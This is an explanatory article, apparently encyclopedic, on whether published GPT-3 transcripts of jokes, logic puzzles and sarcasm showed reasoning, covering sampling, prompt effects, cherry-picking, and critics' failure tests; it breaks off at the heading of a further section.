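# Did GPT-3's jokes, logic and sarcasm show that it could reason? The claims and how they are tested

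## GPT-3 and what people claimed it could do

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. The American AI company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began giving selected users access that June. Some of them published transcripts in which GPT-3 told jokes, wrote parodies, answered logic questions and replied with what looked like sarcasm. Some readers took these transcripts as evidence that a language model could reason. Others answered that the program was recombining patterns from the huge amount of human writing it had trained on. The two sides disagreed partly about what GPT-3 could do and partly about what "reason" means, and people on both sides often failed to separate these questions.

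### How GPT-3 worked

Given a stretch of text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and GPT-3 has a fixed list of about 50,000 of them. During training, OpenAI ran the model over real text and repeatedly adjusted its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to give more probability to the token that actually followed. This lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Nobody programmed in rules of logic or a theory of humour, so any grasp of either that GPT-3 had was learned because it helped with prediction.

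GPT-3 stood out for its size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced it, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of that text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. Another 22% came from web pages that OpenAI had collected by following links, and most of the rest came from two collections of books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI repeated the sources it thought better, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The training text presumably included a good share of the jokes and riddles on the English-language web before 2020.

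GPT-3 continues the text a user types, which is called a prompt. To get an answer, the user has to write a prompt that the answer is likely to follow. In one prompt, Brown and colleagues labelled an ungrammatical sentence "Poor English input" and its corrected version "Good English output". After a few such pairs and one more bad sentence, the most likely continuation is a correction. They call a prompt with several worked examples "few-shot", one with a single example "one-shot", and one with only an instruction "zero-shot". A few-shot prompt typically held between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once.

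The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they can change its results a good deal. On a test called LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples and 86.4% with them. This is partly because the examples make it clear that the answer should be exactly one word.

To turn probabilities into text, the program usually draws the next token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 changes them to roughly 94% and 6%, and 2 changes them to roughly 67% and 33%. At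 temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

The same prompt can produce a witty reply on one attempt and nonsense on the next, and a published transcript records only one set of sampled replies. Benchmark scores often come from a different procedure. For multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to each listed answer, without sampling.

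### Which model people mean by "GPT-3"

The 2020 version of GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Base models "are not trained with instruction following", according to *davinci-002*, OpenAI's product page for a later base model. A base model may answer a question, but it may also continue the text as a forum thread in which nobody answers, because the web has many of those too.

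OpenAI then trained versions of the model further to do what users asked, a process called instruction tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired products, puts "davinci", the full-sized 2020 model, among the base models and puts text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under the heading InstructGPT. OpenAI later classed the last two as GPT-3.5. ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, was a GPT-3.5 model with more training for conversation.

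Many findings that people cite as being about "GPT-3" concern one of the text-davinci models, and some concern ChatGPT. A finding that text-davinci-003 recognises sarcasm doesn't establish whether the 2020 model lacked the ability altogether or had it but needed a better prompt to show it.

People can no longer check claims about the original GPT-3 through OpenAI's public service, because the company shut down davinci and the text-davinci models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI named a newer base model, davinci-002, as davinci's replacement, then scheduled that model to close on 28 September 2026. The evidence about the original GPT-3 is therefore largely what people recorded while it was running.

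### The claims

The earliest claim came from GPT-3's developers. Brown and colleagues wrote that it did well at several tasks requiring "on-the-fly reasoning", including three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words, and using a made-up word after seeing its definition. Given the invented verb "screeg", GPT-3 used the past tense "screeghed" in a sentence the researchers judged plausible if slightly awkward. They produced these examples in one sitting and left none out, which makes them better evidence than most later examples.

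"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, also reported failures. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another and had trouble with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?"

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had spent the previous year generating poetry with GPT-2, the model's predecessor, made much stronger claims. After experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020, Branwen called its writing witty as well as fluent, and praised its satire and literary parodies, which GPT-2 had never managed. GPT-3 did worse with puns and rhymes. Branwen attributed this to tokenization, which gives the model numbered fragments of text instead of letters, and so little direct evidence of how a word sounds.

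Branwen argued that GPT-3's training text was too varied to memorise, so the easiest way for the model to predict it well was to learn abstractions that also apply to new text. If so, the model writes new parodies by doing something fairly close to reasoning. But this argument is about what training should produce, and Branwen's samples could not show that training had produced it, because Branwen had, as he openly said, picked them. That summer Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked how far GPT-3 could reason and published interviews with the model to help answer the question.

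The most prominent academic claim came from the philosopher David Chalmers in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a July 2020 collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence", by which he meant competence across many domains instead of one. It could learn a task from a few examples, write short computer programs from informal instructions, and play chess and Go, though not especially well. He was fascinated that the training was mindless. It consisted only of analysing the statistics of language, but he thought doing this really well required some of the capacities of general intelligence.

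Chalmers qualified all of these claims, though people who quoted his line about hints of general intelligence sometimes left the qualifications out. He granted GPT-3 "at least a weak form of intelligence" only if intelligence is measured by behaviour. He left open whether a system that never connects its words to perception or action can understand anything, and he thought human-level AI was probably still decades away.

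Jokes carried so much weight partly because people had long named humour as something a machine could not have. Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. The list includes falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, doing something really new, and having a sense of humour. Turing remarked that "no support is usually offered for these statements", and suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had met, each of which did one narrow job.

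Against that background, a program that produced a decent joke seemed to have crossed an item off the list. One of Branwen's samples is a paragraph arguing that AI programs will never have a sense of humour. Branwen passed it off as a personal opinion before revealing that GPT-3 had generated it.

Still, Turing's list is not a list of reasoning tasks. Treating humour as evidence of reasoning requires assuming that making a joke involves working out how an ending can be unexpected and yet fit what came before. That is plausible for someone who invents a joke but false for someone who repeats one. Turing saw this difficulty and suggested an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and then why "a winter's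 day" would not. Having the poem stored would not help with the second question. Turing also expected that once people knew the method by which a machine did such things, they would find it "rather base" and stop being impressed.

The sceptics of 2020 backed their distaste for GPT-3's method with arguments. One was that a program that has absorbed much of what people have written may owe its good lines to them. The philosopher Regina Rini, whom Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quotes at length, described GPT-3 as a statistical abstraction of millions of minds, so that when it speaks "it is only us speaking". Shannon Vallor, another philosopher quoted there, argued that no isolated performance, however clever, could amount to understanding, because understanding is a labour that people keep up over a lifetime and with others. The researchers Gary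 Marcus and Ernest Davis compiled questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and Emily Bender and colleagues later gave the general position its best-known label, the "stochastic parrot". Evidence can bear on Rini's objection, since one can look for outputs that nobody had written before. It bears less directly, if at all, on Vallor's, which would stand even if a model answered every question correctly.

### What counts as reasoning

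Reasoning means working out an answer from the information given, using steps that also work on unfamiliar cases. Pattern matching means producing an answer because the question resembles text seen in training. Memorisation is the extreme case, in which the model reproduces a particular passage almost word for word.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who design tests, draws similar distinctions and illustrates them with test questions. One requires naming the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Reasoning can't supply the term "appeal to ignorance" to someone who has never met it. In another, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the test-taker must choose where he might go. The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick out the option "populated areas". The guide calls this second ability "comprehension",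 though most of GPT-3's critics would call it pattern matching.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly than the definition above does, as a search. A system starts from an input x and moves through intermediate states, s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, until it meets some condition for having reached the goal. The choice of each step and the decision when to stop must depend on the results of earlier steps, so having several steps is not enough. GPT-3 produces each token with a single pass through its 96 layers, and a fixed number of layers cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. A one-word answer from GPT-3 would therefore hardly ever qualify as reasoning, whereas an answer that it reached by writing out intermediate steps might.

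Nwadike and colleagues discuss several objections to this. Some researchers would rather measure reasoning inside the model, and others doubt that the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer. Still others count nothing as reasoning without a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave. Nwadike and colleagues reply that mathematics and logic puzzles follow explicit rules and need no such simulation.

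Reasoning is hard to distinguish from pattern-matching even in simple cases. If GPT-3 is told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, and correctly answers that A is bigger than C, it might have seen that very sentence, or it might have picked up a template from hundreds of similar ones. But if the template gives the right answer for every set of names, including invented ones, it starts to look like a rule of inference. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI and co-author of the GPT-3 paper, ran into this problem when the model worked out the pattern in a small language she had made up. In her essay for Zimmermann and colleagues, she asked whether it was generalising or merely combining things it had already seen, and said she had begun to doubt that the two were easy to tell apart. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues were similarly unsure whether few-shot prompts taught the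 model new tasks or helped it recognise old ones, and they suspected that the answer varied from task to task.

A more practical obstacle is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues flagged every test item that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training text, then scored the model again on the rest. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. One exception was a set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of them, and the score fell by 2.6% on the unflagged items.

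This is only partly reassuring, because matching runs of words catches copied text but will usually miss a riddle retold in different words, which is how riddles and jokes tend to spread. It also misses what Nwadike and colleagues call task contamination, which is training on examples of the same kind of problem. As they put it, a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can probably do the next one from habit.

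### Three readings of the claim

"GPT-3 could reason" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

On the output reading, the claim is that GPT-3 sometimes produced outputs that a person would need reasoning to produce. One genuine transcript is enough to establish this, provided that the person in the comparison has not heard the joke or puzzle before. Chalmers makes a very similar claim when he writes that GPT-3 "does many things that would require understanding in humans". Few of the sceptics deny this, and their objection is that little follows from it.

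One reading of the claims is that GPT-3 could handle jokes, logic and sarcasm reliably in unfamiliar cases. No transcript can show this, because it doesn't reveal how many other attempts failed. Testing it requires a batch of new questions, a prompt chosen in advance and a count of every output. The result may also differ between skills. For example, a model could compare sizes correctly but fail to recognize that one sentence implies another.

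The process reading is that the computation that led to the answer was itself reasoning, rather than, for example, a very large collection of associations that happened to give the same result. Test scores are only indirect evidence of this. A model might score well because the questions contain giveaway phrases, or it might make real inferences and score badly because of a clumsy prompt or an unlucky random sample of its output. Researchers would have to trace how the model gets from the prompt to the answer to settle the question, but people who tried GPT-3 through OpenAI's service in 2020 received only its output and had no access to its parameters.

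## How prompts and selection shape a transcript

Anyone who posts a GPT-3 transcript has made choices that affect how clever the model seems. They wrote the prompt, chose which replies to keep, decided when to stop, and judged the result worth posting. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post by a worried early user, describes how these choices add up. The software works much like autocomplete, so it feels natural to discard a dull reply and sample another, which users called rerolling, or to trim a reply where it starts to ramble. People then share only the interesting conversations, and others reshare the best of those.

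### What the prompt contributes

Everything in a prompt affects what GPT-3 is likely to write next, including parts that aren't instructions. Arram Sabeti, another early user, demonstrated this in a July 2020 blog post called *GPT-3*. He gave the model the title and author of an invented story, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. In one version, the line described an award-winning short story, and in another, just a short story. The other two used the phrase "plz enjoy" and the name of the website fanfiction.net.

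Sabeti published the first five stories from each prompt. Under the award-winning heading, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". Under the fan-fiction heading, some children find cockroaches in the dirt and their parents call scientists. The fan fiction also had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti knew which heading each story came from, and five stories per heading is a small sample, but the difference in quality is what one would expect from a program that predicts the kind of text likely to follow each heading.

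The same page has a much funnier piece, an essay in which an AI doubts that humans can think and calls the brain "the worst computer in the known universe". GPT-3 wrote the sentences, but this time Sabeti picked the best responses. Sabeti also came up with the idea of turning the usual doubts about machines on humans. The prompt laid out that thesis and described the essay as "full of dry humor and insightful analogies".

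### The Stephen Hawking interviews

Alex Turner's interviews from the summer of 2020 show the rest of the process unusually well because Turner noted many of the rerolls. Turner used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3 and was open to people without access to OpenAI's own service. In several interviews, the model played a character called Stephen Hawking.

Turner asked Hawking where a bullet fired straight up would go if gravity stopped working after three seconds. Hawking answered, correctly, that it would keep going up and never come back. Hawking then gave the same answer for five minutes of gravity, which is wrong, because an ordinary bullet would have started falling well before then. Turner called the answer incorrect and restated the problem. That left only one other answer, that the bullet would fall, and Hawking gave it. Asked why, Hawking replied "Because... gravity...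 duh", which sounds like sarcasm but repeats an earlier answer word for word.

Next, Turner asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to come down, and Hawking said about two minutes. Gravity slows a rising bullet by 9.8 metres per second every second, so two minutes would stop a bullet fired at 1,176 metres per second, about the speed of a fast rifle bullet. Turner counted the answer as roughly correct. But muzzle speeds range from about 120 metres per second for some old muskets to 1,200 or more for modern rifles, so any guess between 12 seconds and two minutes would have been right for some gun. Hawking stuck to the answer when Turner tried two minutes and one second, then said that after three minutes of gravity the bullet would never come back.

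Rerolls can hide evidence of how a model arrived at its answers. In a set of questions about fire, Hawking said that a fire lit underwater would go out for lack of oxygen, and so would a fire in space, but a fire in a forest would keep burning. Turner's note on the forest question records two rerolls and a discarded reply in which Hawking blamed a lack of oxygen there too. That reply suggests that the model was repeating its last two answers. Without the note, the transcript would seem to show that the model understood why fires go out.

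Turner also noted that only about 30% of the replies to a question about a man pretending to read French were decent. Asked how many birthday cakes a 25-year-old had received at two a year, with one stolen, GPT-3's Hawking answered 586, and many rerolls never produced the right number, 49. Another user tried to repeat the bullet interview and mostly got a Hawking who thought the bullet would rise forever, even with five minutes of gravity. Turner tried again too and found Hawking "quite a bit dumber" than before.

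One reader of the interviews ran a separate session with a prompt that introduced Hawking as a very smart man who answers correctly even though the questions are sometimes silly. When the reader asked what happens if you drop an anvil on your foot, the Hawking character complained that this was a trick and a silly question, repeating the word "silly" from the reader's prompt.

In the same session, Hawking said that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line, in which the questioner politely disagrees and gives the right answer, three. Hawking agrees. The reader concluded that GPT-3 knew more than Hawking's first answer showed. This is partly right, because GPT-3 was writing both characters, and a mistake by one doesn't show what it could have written for the other. But the word "three" was already in the question, and crediting the model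 when either character is right gives it two chances. Hawking's next answer, six cookies on three plates of two, is better evidence because the question didn't contain it. Even so, another user who asked about four plates of two needed about 20 attempts to get eight, while someone else got eight by laying the question out like a textbook exercise.

The most enthusiastic reply to Turner came from a user whose prompt showed a parent teaching a child logic by explaining that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. In GPT-3's continuation, the child asks what the difference is, and the parent answers that a blarg is a hairy man with a big nose who likes pink underwear, while a schminky is an ugly person with no sense of fashion or hygiene. The user saw "total understanding" in this, then reran the prompt several times and got nonsense.

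The user decided that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but that it thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human. If failures are treated as acting while successes count as ability, no result could count against the model. The good reply is also logically weak, because a hairy man in pink underwear may wash daily, so nothing in the definition of a blarg makes every blarg a schminky. The answer is funny and has roughly the right form, and the user graded it generously.

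### AI Dungeon and GPT-3

Many of these users were not testing GPT-3 alone. In August 2020 AI Dungeon's Nick Walton wrote on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020) that the game used the weaker GPT-2 for its first continuation of any custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. GPT-3 wrote nearly everything after that, but Walton's company had trained it further on text adventures, blocked certain tokens, and showed it only about the last 1,000 tokens of a conversation, roughly half of what GPT-3 could take in. Walton called the game "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general".

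Before this came out, one user had asked a character in the game which of two buttons to press, where one button would save people. When the user had built up the conversation reply by reply, seven of ten sampled answers named the right button. When the user pasted the identical conversation in as a single prompt, one of ten did. Walton's explanation is that GPT-2 was answering in the pasted version. That fits much better than the idea that the model's answer depended on how the text had been produced, which should be impossible for a program that receives only the text.

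In Turner's interviews, this affects only the opening reply, although that reply became part of the prompt for all the later ones. It could matter more for the blargs example, where the user got the reply on the first try. The user didn't say whether they used AI Dungeon, but if they did, GPT-2 may have written the reply that people admired.

### The bottomless pit supervisor

The best-known joke credited to GPT-3 is a greentext, a kind of short story from the forum 4chan in which every line starts with ">". According to Know Your Meme's *Bottomless Pit Supervisor*, a Twitter user posted it on 14 June 2022, and it had more than 72,000 likes within ten days. The narrator's job is to make sure a bottomless pit is bottomless. One day it isn't, and the boss says to make it bottomless again but doesn't know how ("you're the supervisor"). The narrator quits and becomes a regular pit supervisor,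 then goes to the new hole on the first day and finds that "its bottomless".

In *The famous "bottomless pit" AI greentext is fake*, Sean Goedecke worked out from the original screenshot which words the human had typed. The screenshot comes from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, which highlighted generated text in colour. The instructions of r/aigreentext, a Reddit forum for AI greentexts, describe the same highlighting. By this reading, the prompter typed the request for a greentext, the line "bottomless pit supervisor", a stray "to do" in the middle, the words "regular pit supervisor", the whole line about going to the new hole on the first day, and the "its" of the last line. GPT-3 generated the rest, including the "bottomless" that follows "its".

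The human supplied the change of job and nearly all of the last line. GPT-3 did pick the funniest word available, but after a bottomless pit, a regular pit and a new hole, hardly any other last word would make sense. The Playground could display the probability of each generated token, which would show how likely GPT-3 was to choose another word.

Goedecke's title slightly overstates the case, though. GPT-3 appears to have written the conversation with the boss, which is a decent small joke of its own, and Goedecke grants that it filled in the story credibly. The reconstruction also depends on the colours, which some former users remember as unreliable. Goedecke guesses from the stray "to do" that the prompter went through many versions. Know Your Meme identifies the model only as "GPT-3", which could mean the 2020 base model or one of the instruction-tuned versions OpenAI was also offering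 by June 2022.

Other people posted two stories that began with the same opening. In the first, the supervisor jumps into the pit, and then "i keep falling and falling" repeats until the text breaks down. In the second, the bottomless pit slowly fills up while the boss advises keeping an eye on it, and when it is full he comes to look and swears. The second story is mildly funny, and if its prompter typed only the opening, it is better evidence of GPT-3's humour than the famous story.

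### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a fraction p of the replies to a prompt look good. The chance that a single reply looks bad is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent replies all look bad is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one good-looking reply is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one reply in five looks good, someone who generates five replies has a 67% chance of getting at least one good one to post. The chance rises to 89% with ten replies and 99% with twenty.

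Rerolling has an even larger effect on conversations. If each of the ten replies in an interview has a 60% chance of looking good, the chance that all ten do without rerolls is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the interviewer allows up to three draws for each reply, the chance of getting a good one rises to 94%, and the chance that all ten look good rises to about 52%. In practice rerolling probably helps even more, because each good reply kept becomes part of the prompt for the next.

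Selection across users works the same way. If a thousand people each try a prompt once and 1% of replies are brilliant, about ten people will have a brilliant reply to show, even though none of them cherry-picked.

The formula also shows that selection alone can't explain why GPT-3's poems seemed better than GPT-2's. Gwern Branwen reported reading 50 to 100 poems from the largest version of GPT-2 to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt, the figure was about one in five, or perhaps one in three. Someone who draws five samples then has a 5–10% chance of getting at least one worth showing with GPT-2 and a 67–87% chance with GPT-3. Since the amount of selection is the same, the improvement was real, at least by Branwen's taste. However, these are rough estimates by one enthusiastic reader, and they concern whether a poem is worth showing, not whether an answer is right.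 They also leave out the samples Branwen used while tuning the prompt.

### Can sampling prove what a model knows?

Branwen concluded from this experience that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because a failure may come from a poor prompt or an unlucky sample. When *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* raised the problem of cherry-picking, Branwen replied that bad prompting was the bigger bias. Cherry-picking might make a one-in-a-hundred reply look typical, but a bad prompt could make a reliable ability almost never appear. Critics also had reasons to select, as Marcus and Davis did when they collected GPT-3's failures.

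Branwen is right that one failure proves little. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 will give the same wrong answer every time if the most likely continuation of the prompt is wrong. Branwen said that this explained some widely shared errors, and that GPT-3 got the answer right under other settings.

Repeated failures can still be evidence that GPT-3 lacks an ability. If a prompt fails twenty times out of twenty, its true success rate is unlikely to be over 14%, because by the formula above a prompt with that rate would fail every time in only about 5% of such tests. This result applies only to that one prompt, so a tester would have to repeat the test with others. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can be more informative than its replies. Branwen gave GPT-3 a parity task, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and found that it put almost exactly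 50% on each answer however many examples the prompt contained. Branwen took this as evidence that GPT-3 was not learning the task from the examples, and it is good evidence of that.

The other half of the principle, that success proves knowledge, works best when a lucky guess is very unlikely. Researchers now use the selection formula as a score called pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that this score tends towards 100% as k grows for any question a model has some chance of getting right. In one of their tests, a small later model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem in a set given 8,192 tries at each, but the correct answers across the set took only 30 different values.

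Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. On five sets of mathematics problems unlike those used to train the models they compared, the same Qwen model solved 15% of problems at least one time in five, but only 1% at least four times in five. Whether it "can" solve the other 14% depends on how often one thinks it must succeed. Turner raised the same question in 2020, asking whether a model understands gravity if it gives Einstein's account 10% of the time, Newton's 20% and a non sequitur the other 70%.

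A prompt can contain the answer, so Branwen's standard, that what matters is whether any prompt works, is too generous if taken literally. Turner's correction about the bullet left Hawking only one option, and the pit prompt left only one sensible word. Even when the prompts don't contain the answer, a searcher who knows it can keep trying until the model produces it. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, someone who tries ten wordings has a 99.9% chance of finding one that "works", but only because that person can recognize the right answer.

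To avoid this, testers can tune a prompt on one set of questions, then test it unchanged on questions whose answers played no part in the tuning. Automatic selection can also be fair. OpenAI's service had a "best of" setting that generated several replies and returned the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This uses no outside knowledge of the right answer, but testers should report when the setting is on, because a model with it is a different system from one without it. These methods don't rule out contamination, which needs separate checks.

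### What a fair report records

A fair report gives the exact model and settings and the full prompt, with a clear mark where the human's words end. It also includes the number of prompts the tester tried before this one and every reply, even the discarded ones. Turner came to do much of this by noting rerolls, describing the range of replies around any impressive one, varying the stories and including some failures. Turner also acknowledged that AI Dungeon didn't save discarded replies, and that being told 70% of answers were dumb doesn't have the same effect as seeing them. Sabeti's story experiment does better because it gives the settings and mentions that 4 of 24 outputs were not stories and were left out.

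Someone who has saved every reply can calculate the chance of success for any number of tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on how further training changes what models can solve, uses the standard method. If c of n saved replies are correct, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct reply is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The paper recommends reporting this chance for many values of k, because training can make a model's first try more likely to succeed while reducing the number of problems it ever solves.

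Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report both ends of this range for current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote easy questions in groups of four close variants and sampled six answers to each question. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. With four tries at each variant, the models got at least one right answer in every group, but they got all sixteen right in only 86% of groups on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right in about 61% of groups, so the errors must cluster in particular questions.

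Kelly and colleagues also selected their questions, but in the opposite direction from GPT-3's admirers. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong at least once, then dropped those that too many people found hard or that turned out to be ambiguous. They published the rule for each step and the number of questions it removed, so readers can tell that the scores come from questions chosen because a model had answered them wrongly.

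## Lists of failures and retests on later models

The best-known list of GPT-3's mistakes comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. OpenAI didn't give them access to the model, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts in August 2020. That month, Marcus and Davis published six of the failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article in which they argued that GPT-3 has a poor grasp of reality. Other critics wrote more questions, defenders found prompts that fixed some of the errors, and people later gave the same questions to newer models. Many readers were too quick to conclude from the failures that GPT-3 lacked an ability, or from the later successes that the critics had been wrong.

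### The 157 tests

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all of its prompts and GPT-3's answers. A typical prompt is the start of a story that calls for everyday knowledge, such as how to get a wide table through a narrow doorway. Marcus and Davis graded a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it clearly wasn't, and flawed if it fell in between. The 157 tests gave 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

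Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless", and they are right. They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them in AI Dungeon, and discarded those it handled well without recording how many. This makes GPT-3 look worse than a fair sample would, but it's hard to say by how much. AI Dungeon used GPT-2 for its first reply to a custom prompt, so they may have discarded some prompts because GPT-2, the older model, handled them well.

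GPT-3's success rate also depended on the settings. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7 with a penalty for repetition. Sorted by setting, the published results show 48 successes in 82 tests (59%) at zero and 23 in 75 (31%) at 0.7. At the higher temperature, GPT-3 more often began sensibly and then strayed, and Marcus and Davis graded the whole continuation. In one story, a sack of potatoes is lying on top of the flour. GPT-3 correctly moved the potatoes but then added that someone had stolen the butter, so they counted the answer as a failure.

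A stray space at the end of a prompt could change GPT-3's answer. In one prompt, 38 of 60 potential jurors were released, and GPT-3 had to give the size of the jury. It answered 12 when the prompt ended in a space and 22, the right answer, when it didn't.

Some of the grades are debatable. In one story, Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3 has Janet reply that he does, "but he won't have one when I'm through with him". Marcus and Davis call this "entertaining but meaningless" and mark it as a failure. But Penny's objection no longer applies if Janet gets rid of the old top, so the line makes sense as a joke, and an admirer of GPT-3 could have posted it as proof of the model's wit.

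### Cranberry juice and grape juice

In the most famous failure, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" as the next line of a story in which you drink cranberry juice after absentmindedly adding a teaspoon of grape juice. In the story, the drink looks okay, you can't smell anything because you have a cold, and you drink it because you are very thirsty.

Marcus and Davis explain in MIT Technology Review that words like these often follow phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." An intelligent agent, they argue, would work out whether the mixture was safe. They didn't search the training text for this pattern, but their other tests give the explanation some support. They ran the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At a temperature of zero, the drinker ended up in hospital all three times, and Marcus and Davis counted these as successes. But grape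 juice led to an even worse outcome, so the story seems to have mattered more than the ingredient, and the successes are weak evidence that GPT-3 knew bleach was dangerous.

On the other hand, the story strongly hints at danger. A writer would have little reason to mention the drinker's cold unless the drinker was about to miss a warning smell, and a person asked to finish the story might well have the drinker die too. GPT-3's output also included a moral, omitted from the magazine article, that you should know what you are drinking. Because GPT-3 was trained to continue text, its output may be a reasonable ending to the story even if it is a bad answer to "Is this safe?"

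Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection and reported a prompt that avoids the problem. It explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, tells the story, and offers two answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture". They reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. That is a strong argument against relying on GPT-3, but a weaker one against the claim that it knew anything about grape juice. The success is weak evidence too, because guessing would be right half the time. Putting the bleach story in the same format would have helped to show whether GPT-3 was guessing, but they don't report trying it.

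### Questions that make no sense

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, asked GPT-3 direct questions in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* in July 2020. He used the prompt OpenAI suggested for this, which consists of five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered how many eyes a giraffe has. It also got four out of five right when asked which of two things is heavier. Its one mistake was answering that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. It correctly compared a mouse with a toaster, and the web probably has few pages making that comparison, but someone guessing would get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time.

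Some of GPT-3's other errors look like a template filled in badly. It correctly said that 999 comes before 1,000, but put "nine thousand and ninety-nine" before 10,000 and "nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine" before a million. It could write a line of code to reverse a list, but made mistakes reversing a list of eight numbers itself.

Lacker's nonsense questions got the most attention. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. When Lacker asked if it understood these questions, it answered that it did. But Lacker pointed out that the prompt contained no nonsense questions. Every question in it had a straightforward answer, so another straightforward answer was the likely continuation.

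Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" to the question about bonks. Arram Sabeti tried a longer version of the prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. One of those 29 was "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 rejected at first. Sabeti noticed that the only questions in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 accepted the hard drive question after he added two sensible ones.

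The most informative results come from questions that differ by a word or two. GPT-3 rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has but answered that a chicken has two, and it rejected one about a pencil's kidneys but answered that a cow has two. So its rejections depended on more than the form of the question. But it also used shortcuts. It rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", which resembles the prompt's "How do you sporkle a morgle?", and it rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, apparently because the prompt had a silly one.

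Davis suspected that this kind of prompt leads GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, instead of sense from nonsense. He tested this with a prompt that also allowed "I don't know" (Davis, 2022). GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense the odd but meaningful question of whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also said it didn't know whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis judged that it did better than chance but was not reliable. He ran the test in June 2022, when OpenAI's public versions of GPT-3 included instruction-tuned models, so this result may not apply to the model that Lacker used.

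GPT-3 could often recognise nonsense when given a better prompt, so Lacker's transcript doesn't show that it lacked this ability. But people first had to notice what had gone wrong and rewrite the prompt.

### Floridi and Chiriatti's three tests

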